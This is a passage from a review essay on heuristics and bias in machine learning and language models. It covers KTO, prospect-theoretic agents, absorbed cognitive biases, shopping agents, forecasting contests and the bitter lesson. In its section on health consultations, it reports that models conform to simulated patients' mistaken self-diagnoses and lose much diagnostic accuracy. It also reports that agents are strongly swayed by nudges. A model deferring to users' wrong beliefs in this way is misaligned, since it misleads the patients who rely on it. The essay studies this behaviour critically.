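| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.31 | 6.45 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.28 | 7.39 | 7.35 |

Other methods besides KTO learn from single answers. *GRPO-λ* (2025) reports that one of them, DRO, gets better results than KTO. Another, Binary Classifier Optimization, trains the model as a classifier of good and bad answers. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), lowering this classifier's loss also lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss, so the method has a justification that doesn't involve prospect theory.

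KTO left out the part of the theory that describes how people distort probabilities, and its first author has since returned to it in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025). *Humanline* builds on the observation that methods like GRPO, which learn from the current model's own answers, generally beat those that use a fixed dataset. Liu et al. argue that a common safeguard in such methods, a limit on how far one update can shift a probability, resembles the human distortion. They added such distortions to DPO, KTO and GRPO. The new versions matched training on fresh answers even when they used a fixed dataset, and ran up to six times faster, which is useful even if the psychological explanation is wrong.

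### Agents that maximise a prospect-theoretic value

KTO borrows the shape of a value function to learn from labels. Prospect theory can also be applied more literally, by having an agent maximise the subjective value of its total reward instead of the average. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms for this. The agent has to estimate the whole distribution of its rewards, because the weight on each outcome depends on how it ranks among the others. The best policy may also be random. If the agent overweights rare wins, taking a long shot occasionally can score higher than taking it always or never.

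Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula for the direction in which to adjust an agent's policy when its objective follows cumulative prospect theory. The formula generalises the standard one for average reward. They proved that their algorithm converges to a point where small adjustments no longer help, though this may not be the best policy overall because the objective can have several peaks.

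These results show how to build such an agent, but not that it will earn more. By definition, an agent that maximises average reward earns at least as much on average. Suppose a trading program can take 1,000 independent bets, each with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If it evaluates each bet separately using the value function above, it rejects them all and gives up an expected $50,000, although the chance of an overall loss is negligible. If it evaluates the total instead, it accepts them. A designer who wants caution therefore has to decide which losses matter and over what period, and may do better to limit those losses directly.

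### Being loss-averse and understanding people who are

An agent can also use prospect theory to predict people without sharing their preferences. In their survey, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat predicting people and sharing their preferences as separate design problems, and stress that machines shouldn't assume the people they deal with are perfectly rational. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that earlier uses of prospect theory in machine learning were mostly in human-robot interaction. A robot working beside someone who avoids small risks will predict that person's next move better with a loss-averse model, while its own objective is still to finish the task safely and quickly.

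A model of people should predict what they do, so it should include the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 and the overweighting of rare events if they improve its predictions. An agent's own objective should match what its users want on reflection, which may not include refusing a long series of favourable bets. KTO involves both concerns, because it uses a theory of human value to decide how a model should change. If loss-averse people supply the labels, their thumbs-down may already reflect that aversion, and a larger λ_U would then count it twice.

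## Language models: heuristics absorbed from people and heuristics added on purpose

Language models can absorb heuristics that no designer chose, because their basic training teaches them to predict the next word in text that people wrote. If 80 per cent of the texts that discuss a puzzle give the tempting wrong answer, a model that predicts those texts perfectly will give that answer 80 per cent of the time. Its training score depends on matching the text, whether or not the text is right.

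A bias that a language model absorbed from people is there only because people write that way, so it is no evidence that a built-in heuristic works. Nobody can set the strength of an absorbed bias directly, whereas an engineer who adds shrinkage on purpose can check whether it improves a forecast and adjust its strength.

### Copied habits and useful shortcuts

In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) call this kind of copying "mimetic absorption". They expect a heuristic acquired this way to appear at random and in all kinds of problems. They contrast it with instrumental use, in which a model saves the shortcut for problems too hard to work out in full. A system that used heuristics instrumentally would solve tic-tac-toe exactly and use rules of thumb only for something like 100-dimensional chess.

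They used the Linda problem, a classic test by Tversky and Kahneman, to check whether language models had absorbed human heuristics. People read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many commit the conjunction fallacy by choosing the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

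GPT-4-Turbo made no errors in 100 trials that changed only Linda's name. The researchers then replaced her description with a paragraph about a hobby and asked whether its author was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and like the hobby. The model chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely, 73 per cent of the time. When they asked which of two such people was more likely to have written the paragraph, it chose the one who also liked the hobby 96 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may come from how the model read the question, since "an accountant" next to "an accountant who likes sailing" can suggest an accountant who doesn't like sailing. But the model corrected itself when the researchers pointed out that anyone who fits the second description also fits the first.

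Mukherjee and Chang tested for instrumental use with a guessing game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is 0.9, no sensible player picks a number above 90. Players who realise this won't go above 81, and after n rounds of reasoning the ceiling is 100 × 0.9ⁿ. The usual textbook solution is the limit, zero. Mukherjee and Chang told the models to stop after a stated number of rounds of reasoning, and said that the other players were copies with the same instructions. The table gives the average choices.

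| Rounds | Ceiling | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told it could write over 3,000 words | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 38.8 | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 25.5 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
| 11 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| 26 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-4 gave the textbook answer of zero more often than GPT-4-Turbo. Mukherjee and Chang attribute this to GPT-4's smaller context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, and conclude that models use the shortcut when resources are limited. However, the calculation fits easily into either window, and the two models differ in other ways. Mukherjee and Chang also report that telling the models how much they could write made no clear difference. But when the fraction was 0.9, telling GPT-4 this moved its average towards the ceiling for every number of rounds they tried.

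They argue that the models learned the answer of zero from explanations of the game, not from people's play. But people wrote those explanations too. A model can therefore absorb a shortcut from human text and still use it mainly when a calculation is long, which would make the shortcut both mimetic and instrumental.

### From vanishing errors to uneven ones

Early results suggested that better models would stop making human errors. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave models cognitive reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Earlier models tended to give the tempting answer, while the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. Writing out their reasoning helped, but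 the ChatGPT models solved most of the problems even when told to answer as briefly as possible.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave five models three standard psychological tests of decisions under uncertainty, risk and changing rules. The models generally decided well, but not in the way people do. In contrast, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), by Cherep, Maes and Singh, found that small changes in how a choice is presented affected agents much more than people.

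By 2026, the results depended heavily on the model and the test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on sunk costs in which one team found little effect and another found effects that varied in strength and direction. Search agents varied similarly in the anchoring experiments described earlier. The review also cites a 2024 finding that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can strengthen some biases, so unintended biases could come from this training as well as from human text.

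### Jev

In autumn 2026, Imperatrice and colleagues collected 41,500 responses from Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices, scores and probabilities, rather than text, for other software to use. The company calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.

Jev answered nine cognitive reflection problems correctly in all 500 responses to each. It also answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 responses. In a version with a different occupation and activist group, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. The researchers then wrote 30 more versions, and Jev was wrong in 54 per cent of the 15,000 responses. It was always right on 11 of these versions and always wrong on nine. In two versions, reversing the order of the answers changed its accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent.

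Similarly, Mukherjee and Chang found in 2024 that a model passed the classic problem but failed variations on it. Memorising the classic problem would explain both results, though Imperatrice and colleagues say their data do not establish this. Either way, a developer who tested Jev only on the classic problem would have concluded that it did not commit the conjunction fallacy.

The other biases were mostly weak or inconsistent. To test anchoring, the researchers mentioned the sum of two dice before asking how long a shoplifter's prison sentence should be. Jev's implied sentence was 0.3 months longer after a sum of 9 than after a sum of 3, whereas legal professionals' sentences in the original experiment differed by about 2.5 months. In a test of sunk costs, Jev's answer was always not to invest more, but past spending raised the probability it assigned to investing from 1 per cent to about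 6 or 7 per cent in the original problem, and from zero to about 9 per cent in the edited one.

People take more risks when outcomes are presented as losses. Presenting them this way raised Jev's probability for the risky option by 34 points in the original problem but lowered it by 11 in the edited one, so Jev had not absorbed a general human tendency here.

Shifts like these can matter even when the chosen answer stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service program that acts automatically when Jev's probability is at least 80 per cent and otherwise calls in a person. A fall from 83 to 77 per cent would therefore mean calling in a person instead of acting automatically. Jev's users can only find its weak points by testing. Take-the-best can also give wrong answers, but anyone can work out in advance which answer it will give, and the order of the options doesn't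 affect it.

### Agents that shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues had 17 language models choose between two similar products in a simulated online shop. They varied the products' ratings, prices and order, and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to some of them. For comparison, 30 people made 1,500 of the same choices. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen.

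| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Added line, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 (uncertain) | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 (uncertain) | 9.4 (uncertain) | not tested | not tested |

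Several models behaved roughly as if they were using take-the-best, with ratings as the first cue and price as the second. When ratings were equal, price almost entirely determined the choices of o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. When prices were equal too, the added lines had much more influence on o3 and GPT-5. The match isn't exact, because price also had some effect when ratings could differ. GPT-4.1 Nano followed a much worse rule, nearly always buying whichever product it was shown first.

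Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased. That description is fair for GPT-4.1 Nano's response to the order of viewing, because order carries no information about quality. It is less clearly fair for responses to ratings and prices. If a user has stated no preferences and two products are otherwise similar, buying the better-rated one is a sensible default. The people may have responded less to ratings and prices because they had tastes of their own. Cherep and colleagues point out that ratings often correlate poorly with objective quality, but they did not measure whether the agents' choices were good ones. Their results show that language models can behave as if they follow a simple rule, but not that the rule helps the buyer.

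A single sentence about the user in the instructions could change the rule the agents followed. When the instructions said that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of expert recommendations almost disappeared. Agents told that the user highly valued them followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. Developers can use this to correct an agent's priorities, but an agent told that the user has a tight budget may sacrifice too much quality to save a little money.

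### Patients with a mistaken self-diagnosis

A tendency to go along with the user can do more harm in medicine. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested this tendency with 1,273 multiple-choice cases based on the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the biased condition, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, without hiding the others. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

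| Model | Accuracy with neutral patient | Accuracy with mistaken patient | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up no better than random guessing. The models are old, the newest dating from November 2024, and the more capable ones lost much less accuracy, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The simulated patients also never changed their minds, which makes this a harsher test than many real conversations.

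Zuo and colleagues add that over a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, and take this as a sign of conformity. This is weak evidence because each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match the patient's belief a third of the time. The patient also believed the wrong answer that seemed most plausible. The drop in accuracy compared with a neutral patient is much stronger evidence.

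Prompts that warned the model about bias, or told it to separate facts from opinions, gave small and inconsistent improvements. Giving the finished conversation to a reasoning model, o1-mini, for the final diagnosis raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most models. The gain may have come from o1-mini being new to the conversation, from its being designed for careful reasoning, or both. Giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the first model would help to separate the two effects.

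### Looking for a bias, with permission to abstain

Some researchers have tried to use human psychology deliberately. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that some biases can improve a language model's decisions if the model moderates them and is allowed to decline to answer. The team wrote 205 multiple-choice questions about eight errors, including base-rate neglect, anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy.

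The plain prompt asked only for an answer. A second prompt told the model to define cognitive bias and look for it in the decision. A third named the specific bias that the question was designed to trigger, and told the model to define and look for that. The researchers ran each prompt with and without an extra option, "I am not sure". The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right: plain prompt, must answer | Right: named bias, must answer | Right: named bias, may abstain | Wrong: named bias, may abstain |
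|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.2 | 79.0 | 56.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 44.4 | 80.0 | 64.9 | 6.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 22.4 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 31.7 |

Zhong and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 reached 93.5 per cent accuracy with the bias named and the option to abstain, but that figure excludes the 40 per cent of questions it skipped. Being able to abstain led it to give about 23 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If a skipped question scores zero, abstaining is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This probably holds for choosing a drug dose but not for recommending a film.

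Accuracy improved, and the researchers included a plain control. But the prompts told the models to look for a bias and avoid it. No condition added a heuristic, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that biases can help. The prompts also gave away much of the answer by naming the bias, which a real user seldom knows. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to identify the bias itself, it named the exact one 65 per cent of the time and a close match another 15 per cent of the time.

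The models were also very sensitive to small changes in the prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 20 per cent of the questions about sample size right when it had to answer and 93 per cent when it could abstain, although it abstained on only one of the 30. Swings this large make it hard to attribute an improvement to any psychological idea in the prompt.

### Simpler choices and rules of elimination

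Another approach is to simplify the decision instead of giving the model a rule. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) does this with auctions and matching problems, where theory gives the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction, an agent has to work out a complete bid in advance. In an ascending auction, it only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. An agent that values an item at $50 can safely stay in until the price reaches $50.

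In four families of models, agents bid substantially closer to the best strategy in the ascending format than when they had to state a complete bid. Explaining why honest bids were safe also helped, but prompts to plan through the rounds of a matching problem or to think about opponents made play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues took the idea from theories of what people find simple. Their result fits the notion of ecological rationality, except that here the designer changed the environment to suit the decision-maker.

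Elimination by aspects is another human rule that designers might borrow. A person choosing a restaurant might first rule out the expensive ones, then those too far away, and so on until one remains. Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations*, studied 955 Korean conversations about food and travel to suggest designs for conversational AI. Elimination made up only 1.6 per cent of the heuristics they counted, but when someone used it, the speakers reached a decision 6.9 times as often as they failed to, compared with an average ratio of 2.4.

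Elimination may help people decide, or people may start eliminating options when they are already close to a decision. Kang and colleagues also measured only whether people reached a decision, not how good the decision was, and they did not test a machine. An assistant that ruled out options early might help a hesitant user, but it might also discard the option the user would have liked best.

Some models already use a form of elimination without being told to. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), models solving logic problems tended to switch to ruling out possibilities one observation at a time as the problems grew, although models in the Qwen family mostly did not do this on one type of problem. The switch looks like instrumental use, and it is a more convincing example than the beauty contest because the method suits the task. But ruling out what the evidence contradicts is ordinary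 logic. Elimination by aspects is riskier because it can reject a restaurant for being slightly too expensive, however good the food is.

None of these experiments tested take-the-best directly. A direct test would give a model the cues in order of validity, tell it to stop at the first cue on which the options differ, and compare its accuracy and compute use with those under a plain prompt and under a prompt to weigh all the cues.

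### When longer deliberation lowers accuracy

People who favour simple rules sometimes point to the common cases where a language model does worse after reasoning for longer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that reasoning step by step can lower a model's accuracy on tasks where people also do worse when they deliberate.

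*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses two possible reasons for this that don't involve heuristics: errors that accumulate with each step, and limits on how much a model can attend to. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and any error spoils the answer, a three-step answer is right 94 per cent of the time and a 15-step answer only 74 per cent. This is a reason to avoid unnecessary steps, which a stopping rule like those described under satisficing might do, but not a reason to ignore evidence or decide on a single cue.

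Longer reasoning can lead a model into a human-like bias. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that, after thinking, searched for confirmation of its existing assumption. Without the thinking step, it sent a neutral query and found the answer at once. In other cases, the agent reasoned that it didn't need a tool and then got the calculation wrong.

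*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people know or believe, models failed more often when they deliberated longer, and that limiting the length of deliberation helped. The models also tended to take a shortcut, starting from the answer options and looking for a justification. Removing this shortcut by making them reason first and compare with the options afterwards improved their answers. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some physics questions, where the first answer was sometimes right. A designer therefore can't assume that either more or less reasoning is generally better for common-sense questions.

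Bogdan's experiment, discussed earlier, did compare reasoning with direct answers. But the 17-point loss is for all the reasoning conditions combined, including one that allowed at most three steps, so it doesn't show that long reasoning is worse than short. The loss was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, less certain in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

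The scoring also makes the experiment better evidence about when models admit uncertainty than about when they reason well. Of the 31 questions with no settled answer, 20 were forecasts. A model that reasoned its way to a best guess instead of choosing "cannot be determined" got no credit, even though people usually want a best guess from a forecaster. One question in the pilot run did have an answer. It invented a type of sequence in which each term is at most (1 + 1/k) times the one before, where k is the earlier term's position, and asked whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on qualifies. It does, but Bogdan treats "cannot be determined" as the conclusion that longer reasoning should reach.

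Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, tested whether weak evidence is a sign that more reasoning will help. None of their 15 comparisons showed a reliable difference between weak and strong evidence. They also gave models drafts that contained the right answer next to wrong figures, and asked them to check the figures against the source. Qwen3-14B, which could solve these problems from scratch, lost 61 of 63 correct answers after reviews of under 40 tokens. When it was asked more generally to check the calculation and had up to 1,024 tokens, it lost seven. A larger model kept all 72 of its correct answers with 512 tokens for the review.

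## Choosing a heuristic, and whether more data and computation make it unnecessary

Every heuristic described so far helps in some settings and does harm in others, so a system that contains several needs a way to choose among them, and choosing takes data. Take-the-best beat regression on house prices after 20 training pairs and lost to it after 100, but a program with only 20 pairs has too little data to tell which method is better. Suppose one rule is right in 70 per cent of cases and another in 75 per cent, and exactly one of them is right in 15 per cent of cases. A program would need about 240 test cases for the gap between the rules to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, and with that much data it may no longer need a heuristic.

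The way out is to use experience from other problems.

### Learning which strategy pays

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, asked how people choose among their own mental strategies. Comparing the costs and benefits of every strategy in full would usually take longer than just running the most accurate one. Earlier theories therefore assumed that people learn only which strategy works best on average, or best for a few broad types of problem. Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict each strategy's performance from features of the problem that they can see at a glance. The value of using a strategy on a problem is then

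expected reward − cost per second × expected time.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and each second of computing subtracts 1 point. A simple rule that is right 70 per cent of the time and takes a tenth of a second has an expected value of 6.9. A full model that is right 80 per cent of the time and takes two seconds has an expected value of 6, so the simple rule is better. If a right answer is worth 100 points, the expected values are 69.9 and 78, and the full model is better.

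The program estimates reward and time as weighted sums of the problem's features, and updates the weights each time it uses a strategy. This makes the choice of strategy a contextual bandit problem. The program uses Thompson sampling, so it sometimes tries a strategy whose performance is still uncertain.

The researchers tested the theory on people, using two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort passes back and forth through the list, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Merge sort divides the list into small pieces and combines them. The researchers used pilot studies to estimate how many seconds people need for each comparison and move. By those estimates, a fully reversed list of 64 numbers would take about 17 minutes with cocktail sort and 7 minutes with merge sort. A list already in order would take half a minute with cocktail sort and still take 7 minutes with merge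 sort.

After 11 practice lists, 100 people chose a sorting method for each of 18 new lists. They picked merge sort for 82 per cent of the long, nearly reversed lists but only 30 per cent of the long, nearly sorted ones. 83 per cent of people chose merge sort more often when it was faster. The model showed the same pattern in 70.5 per cent of simulations, so people did better than the model predicted. Most versions of the earlier theories did not reproduce the pattern.

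*Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea as a tool for computers. A program chose among seven sorting algorithms after training on 1,000 lists. It reached 88 per cent of the highest possible speed, including the time it spent choosing, while nine versions of the psychological theories all stayed below 30 per cent. It also finished a set of sorting tasks in 28 seconds, against 102.5 for an existing selection method. Part of that advantage came from having more algorithms to choose from, as the program took 48 seconds when limited to the three that the existing method used.

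But sorting is a very favourable test. Every algorithm gives the right answer, so only the time varies, and the program can measure a list's length and approximate order before it starts. A forecaster can count the available records but can't see whether the environment is about to change, and the choice between recency and a long average depends on that. The method also needs many earlier problems, which a designer facing a new kind of task doesn't have. Lieder and Griffiths's simulation of people choosing between gambles was first trained on 1,440 gambles. It then used quick heuristics more often under time pressure, as people do.

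### Heuristics that emerge under a limit

Lieder and Griffiths's selector starts with a list of strategies. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network to find its own, using meta-learning as Lake and Baroni did. In each small task, the network made ten comparisons between two options described by four cues, and received the correct answer after each comparison. The cues' true weights changed from task to task.

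Training minimised

prediction error + β × description length,

where description length is the number of bits needed to store the network's settings. With β at zero, the network can be as complicated as it likes. A larger β forces it to find a simpler way of learning.

Binz and colleagues trained the network in three environments that differed in what information about the cues was available in advance. They then gave people similar tasks, presented as sports contests between aliens.

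| Known in advance | What the limited network learned to do | People whose choices fitted this best |
|---|---|---|
| Which cues matter most | Decide on the top cue alone | 23 of 28 |
| Which direction each cue points | Weight all cues equally | 24 of 24 |
| Neither | Give each cue its own weight | 22 of 27 |

The second row agrees with the proof by Parpart and colleagues that known signs and a strong prior lead to tallying. The third experiment used only two cues, because many people did little better than chance with four. The human results are still striking, because earlier studies had found people relying on a single cue mainly when looking at more cues required time, money or effort.

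Without the limit, the network tended to use the heuristics only in the first few comparisons of a task, then began to weigh several cues. Binz and colleagues conclude that a heuristic is justified only when it is adapted to the environment and the learner is short of resources. For a designer, this supports using heuristics to save computation, but gives no reason to expect better accuracy from them when there is enough computation for a larger network.

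This approach also leaves part of the selection problem unsolved, because the network was trained separately for each environment and never had to identify which one it was in. Like Lake and Baroni's network, it also depends on training tasks that resemble the real ones.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks designers should stop building in human ways of thinking. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues from the history of AI that general methods that take advantage of more computation are eventually the most effective, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper while researchers work as if the amount available were fixed. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade.

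Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first but later stops helping and can even hold back progress, because it complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. The breakthrough then comes from search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue, a program based on massive search, beat the world champion in 1997. They objected that people didn't play that way. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Sutton writes that researchers' enormous efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs could search effectively and learn from playing against themselves. Gigerenzer strengthens the case by noting that AlphaGo Zero,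 unlike Deep Blue, had no human knowledge of the game added to it.

Sutton describes a similar history in speech recognition and computer vision, but vision also shows the limits of his lesson. He notes that modern networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image, and assume certain invariances. These structural priors have lasted because they are general and leave the network to learn the rest. A satisficing rule for ending a search is somewhat general in the same way, but a fixed table of points for age and missed court dates is the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton expects to be overtaken.

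Games have another advantage that the essay doesn't discuss. A program that knows the rules of Go can use computation to generate data by playing itself millions of times, whereas more computation can't produce another hundred real financial crises to learn from.

### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer starts from this kind of difference when he responds to the success of chess and Go programs. According to his stable-world principle, complex algorithms suit stable problems with plentiful data, while human heuristics suit unstable ones.

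Gigerenzer takes the distinction between small and large worlds from decision theory. In a "small world", such as a lottery, the decision-maker knows every possible future state and all its consequences. In a "large world", the list of states is incomplete or changes unexpectedly. Gigerenzer classes chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy! as stable, and most prediction of human behaviour as unstable.

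One of his examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to assess more than a million defendants. It relies on over 130 undisclosed variables, yet it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. He also cites a 2015 review of 97 comparisons of forecasting methods, in which complexity increased the error by 27 per cent on average. That review predates modern language models, so it can't show what they can do.

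The boundary of small worlds is also less firm than it looks. Leonard Savage, the statistician who described them, thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory to planning a picnic or playing chess. He excluded chess because it is too big to analyse, but computers mastered it anyway. Since size did not put chess out of reach, Gigerenzer's case has to rest on change and missing information, and human affairs are the natural place to test it.

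### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict the course of a family's life, using data from a study that had followed families over many years. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams predicted six outcomes, including layoff, eviction and job training, and the organisers scored them on data the teams had not seen. Some teams built their models from theory and earlier research, and others started with large numbers of variables, but the best complex models barely beat a simple baseline.

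The scores measure the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone, so equal scores can reflect different absolute reductions. Only 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted, while 23 per cent had a parent in job training. Predicting those rates for everyone gives average squared errors of 0.056 and 0.177. A model that scores 5 per cent on both outcomes therefore reduces the error by 0.003 for eviction and 0.009 for job training.

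Gigerenzer counts the Challenge as evidence for his principle, but it fits his definitions badly. He distinguishes forecasting the future under uncertainty from testing on new cases drawn from the same population, which in his words "creates a small world". The hidden families came from the same study as the training families, so complex models gained little even though the population had not shifted. A more likely reason is that the survey didn't contain enough information about what would happen to each family, or covered too few families for a complex model to find it.

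Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 carefully chosen families from the study to learn why life outcomes are hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They warn that such predictions can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in AI, and that the causes may apply well beyond these families.

Better information can help, though. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used language models to predict these outcomes from childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. These outcomes differ from eviction or layoff, and the results may not carry over to today's pupils. But they suggest that part of the unpredictability came from the limits of what surveys record, and a simple rule that uses a few survey answers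 cannot use an essay.

### Forecasting against people

Forecasting real future events is a harder test of Gigerenzer's principle, because the world can change between the training data and the answer. It also rules out memorised answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, warns that tests on already settled questions can leak information about the outcome, and it casts doubt on claims of human-level forecasting based on such tests.

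The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the average score per question for a team of the top ten bots, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
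| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals, but they are no longer 20 points behind. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

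A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Anyone who wants to rely on AI forecasts therefore also has to find the good bots before the questions are settled.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of, for example, economic figures and share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. One of them, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it for relevance and recency, and combines the forecasts of several models.

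Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with human performance at one point in time. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far lean towards short time horizons. The Metaculus contests meet the first objection, since both teams forecast in the same season, and they give much the same result.

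Some sceptics have changed their minds. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first. De Neufville has been working with one of the companies that make such agents.

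*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) stated in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on ordinary questions. The leaders are usually specialised systems like Cassi, but Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them. Sutton would predict this result, in which the hand-built machinery around a model gives it only a short lead.

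Alexander regards conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as the next challenge. Recency doesn't help with these questions because it gives the same forecast whatever people decide to do, as Moss pointed out about flu and face masks.

### Forecasting against a copied price

Complex models do less well against naive baselines. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which is itself a probability, so the simplest strategy is to repeat it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasters' scores with that strategy. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found none that reliably beat it, though Cassi and the superforecasters' median came close.

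So a program that uses the very simple rule of copying the market price would look about as good as a superforecaster on these questions. But the price combines the judgments of many traders, some of whom may use AI models themselves, and the program depends on their work. Similarly, most of the flu forecast's success came from having the previous week's official figure. A rule that repeats a number is only as good as the source of that number, and a program that copies prices can't answer a question that has no market.

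### Gigerenzer's examples in 2026

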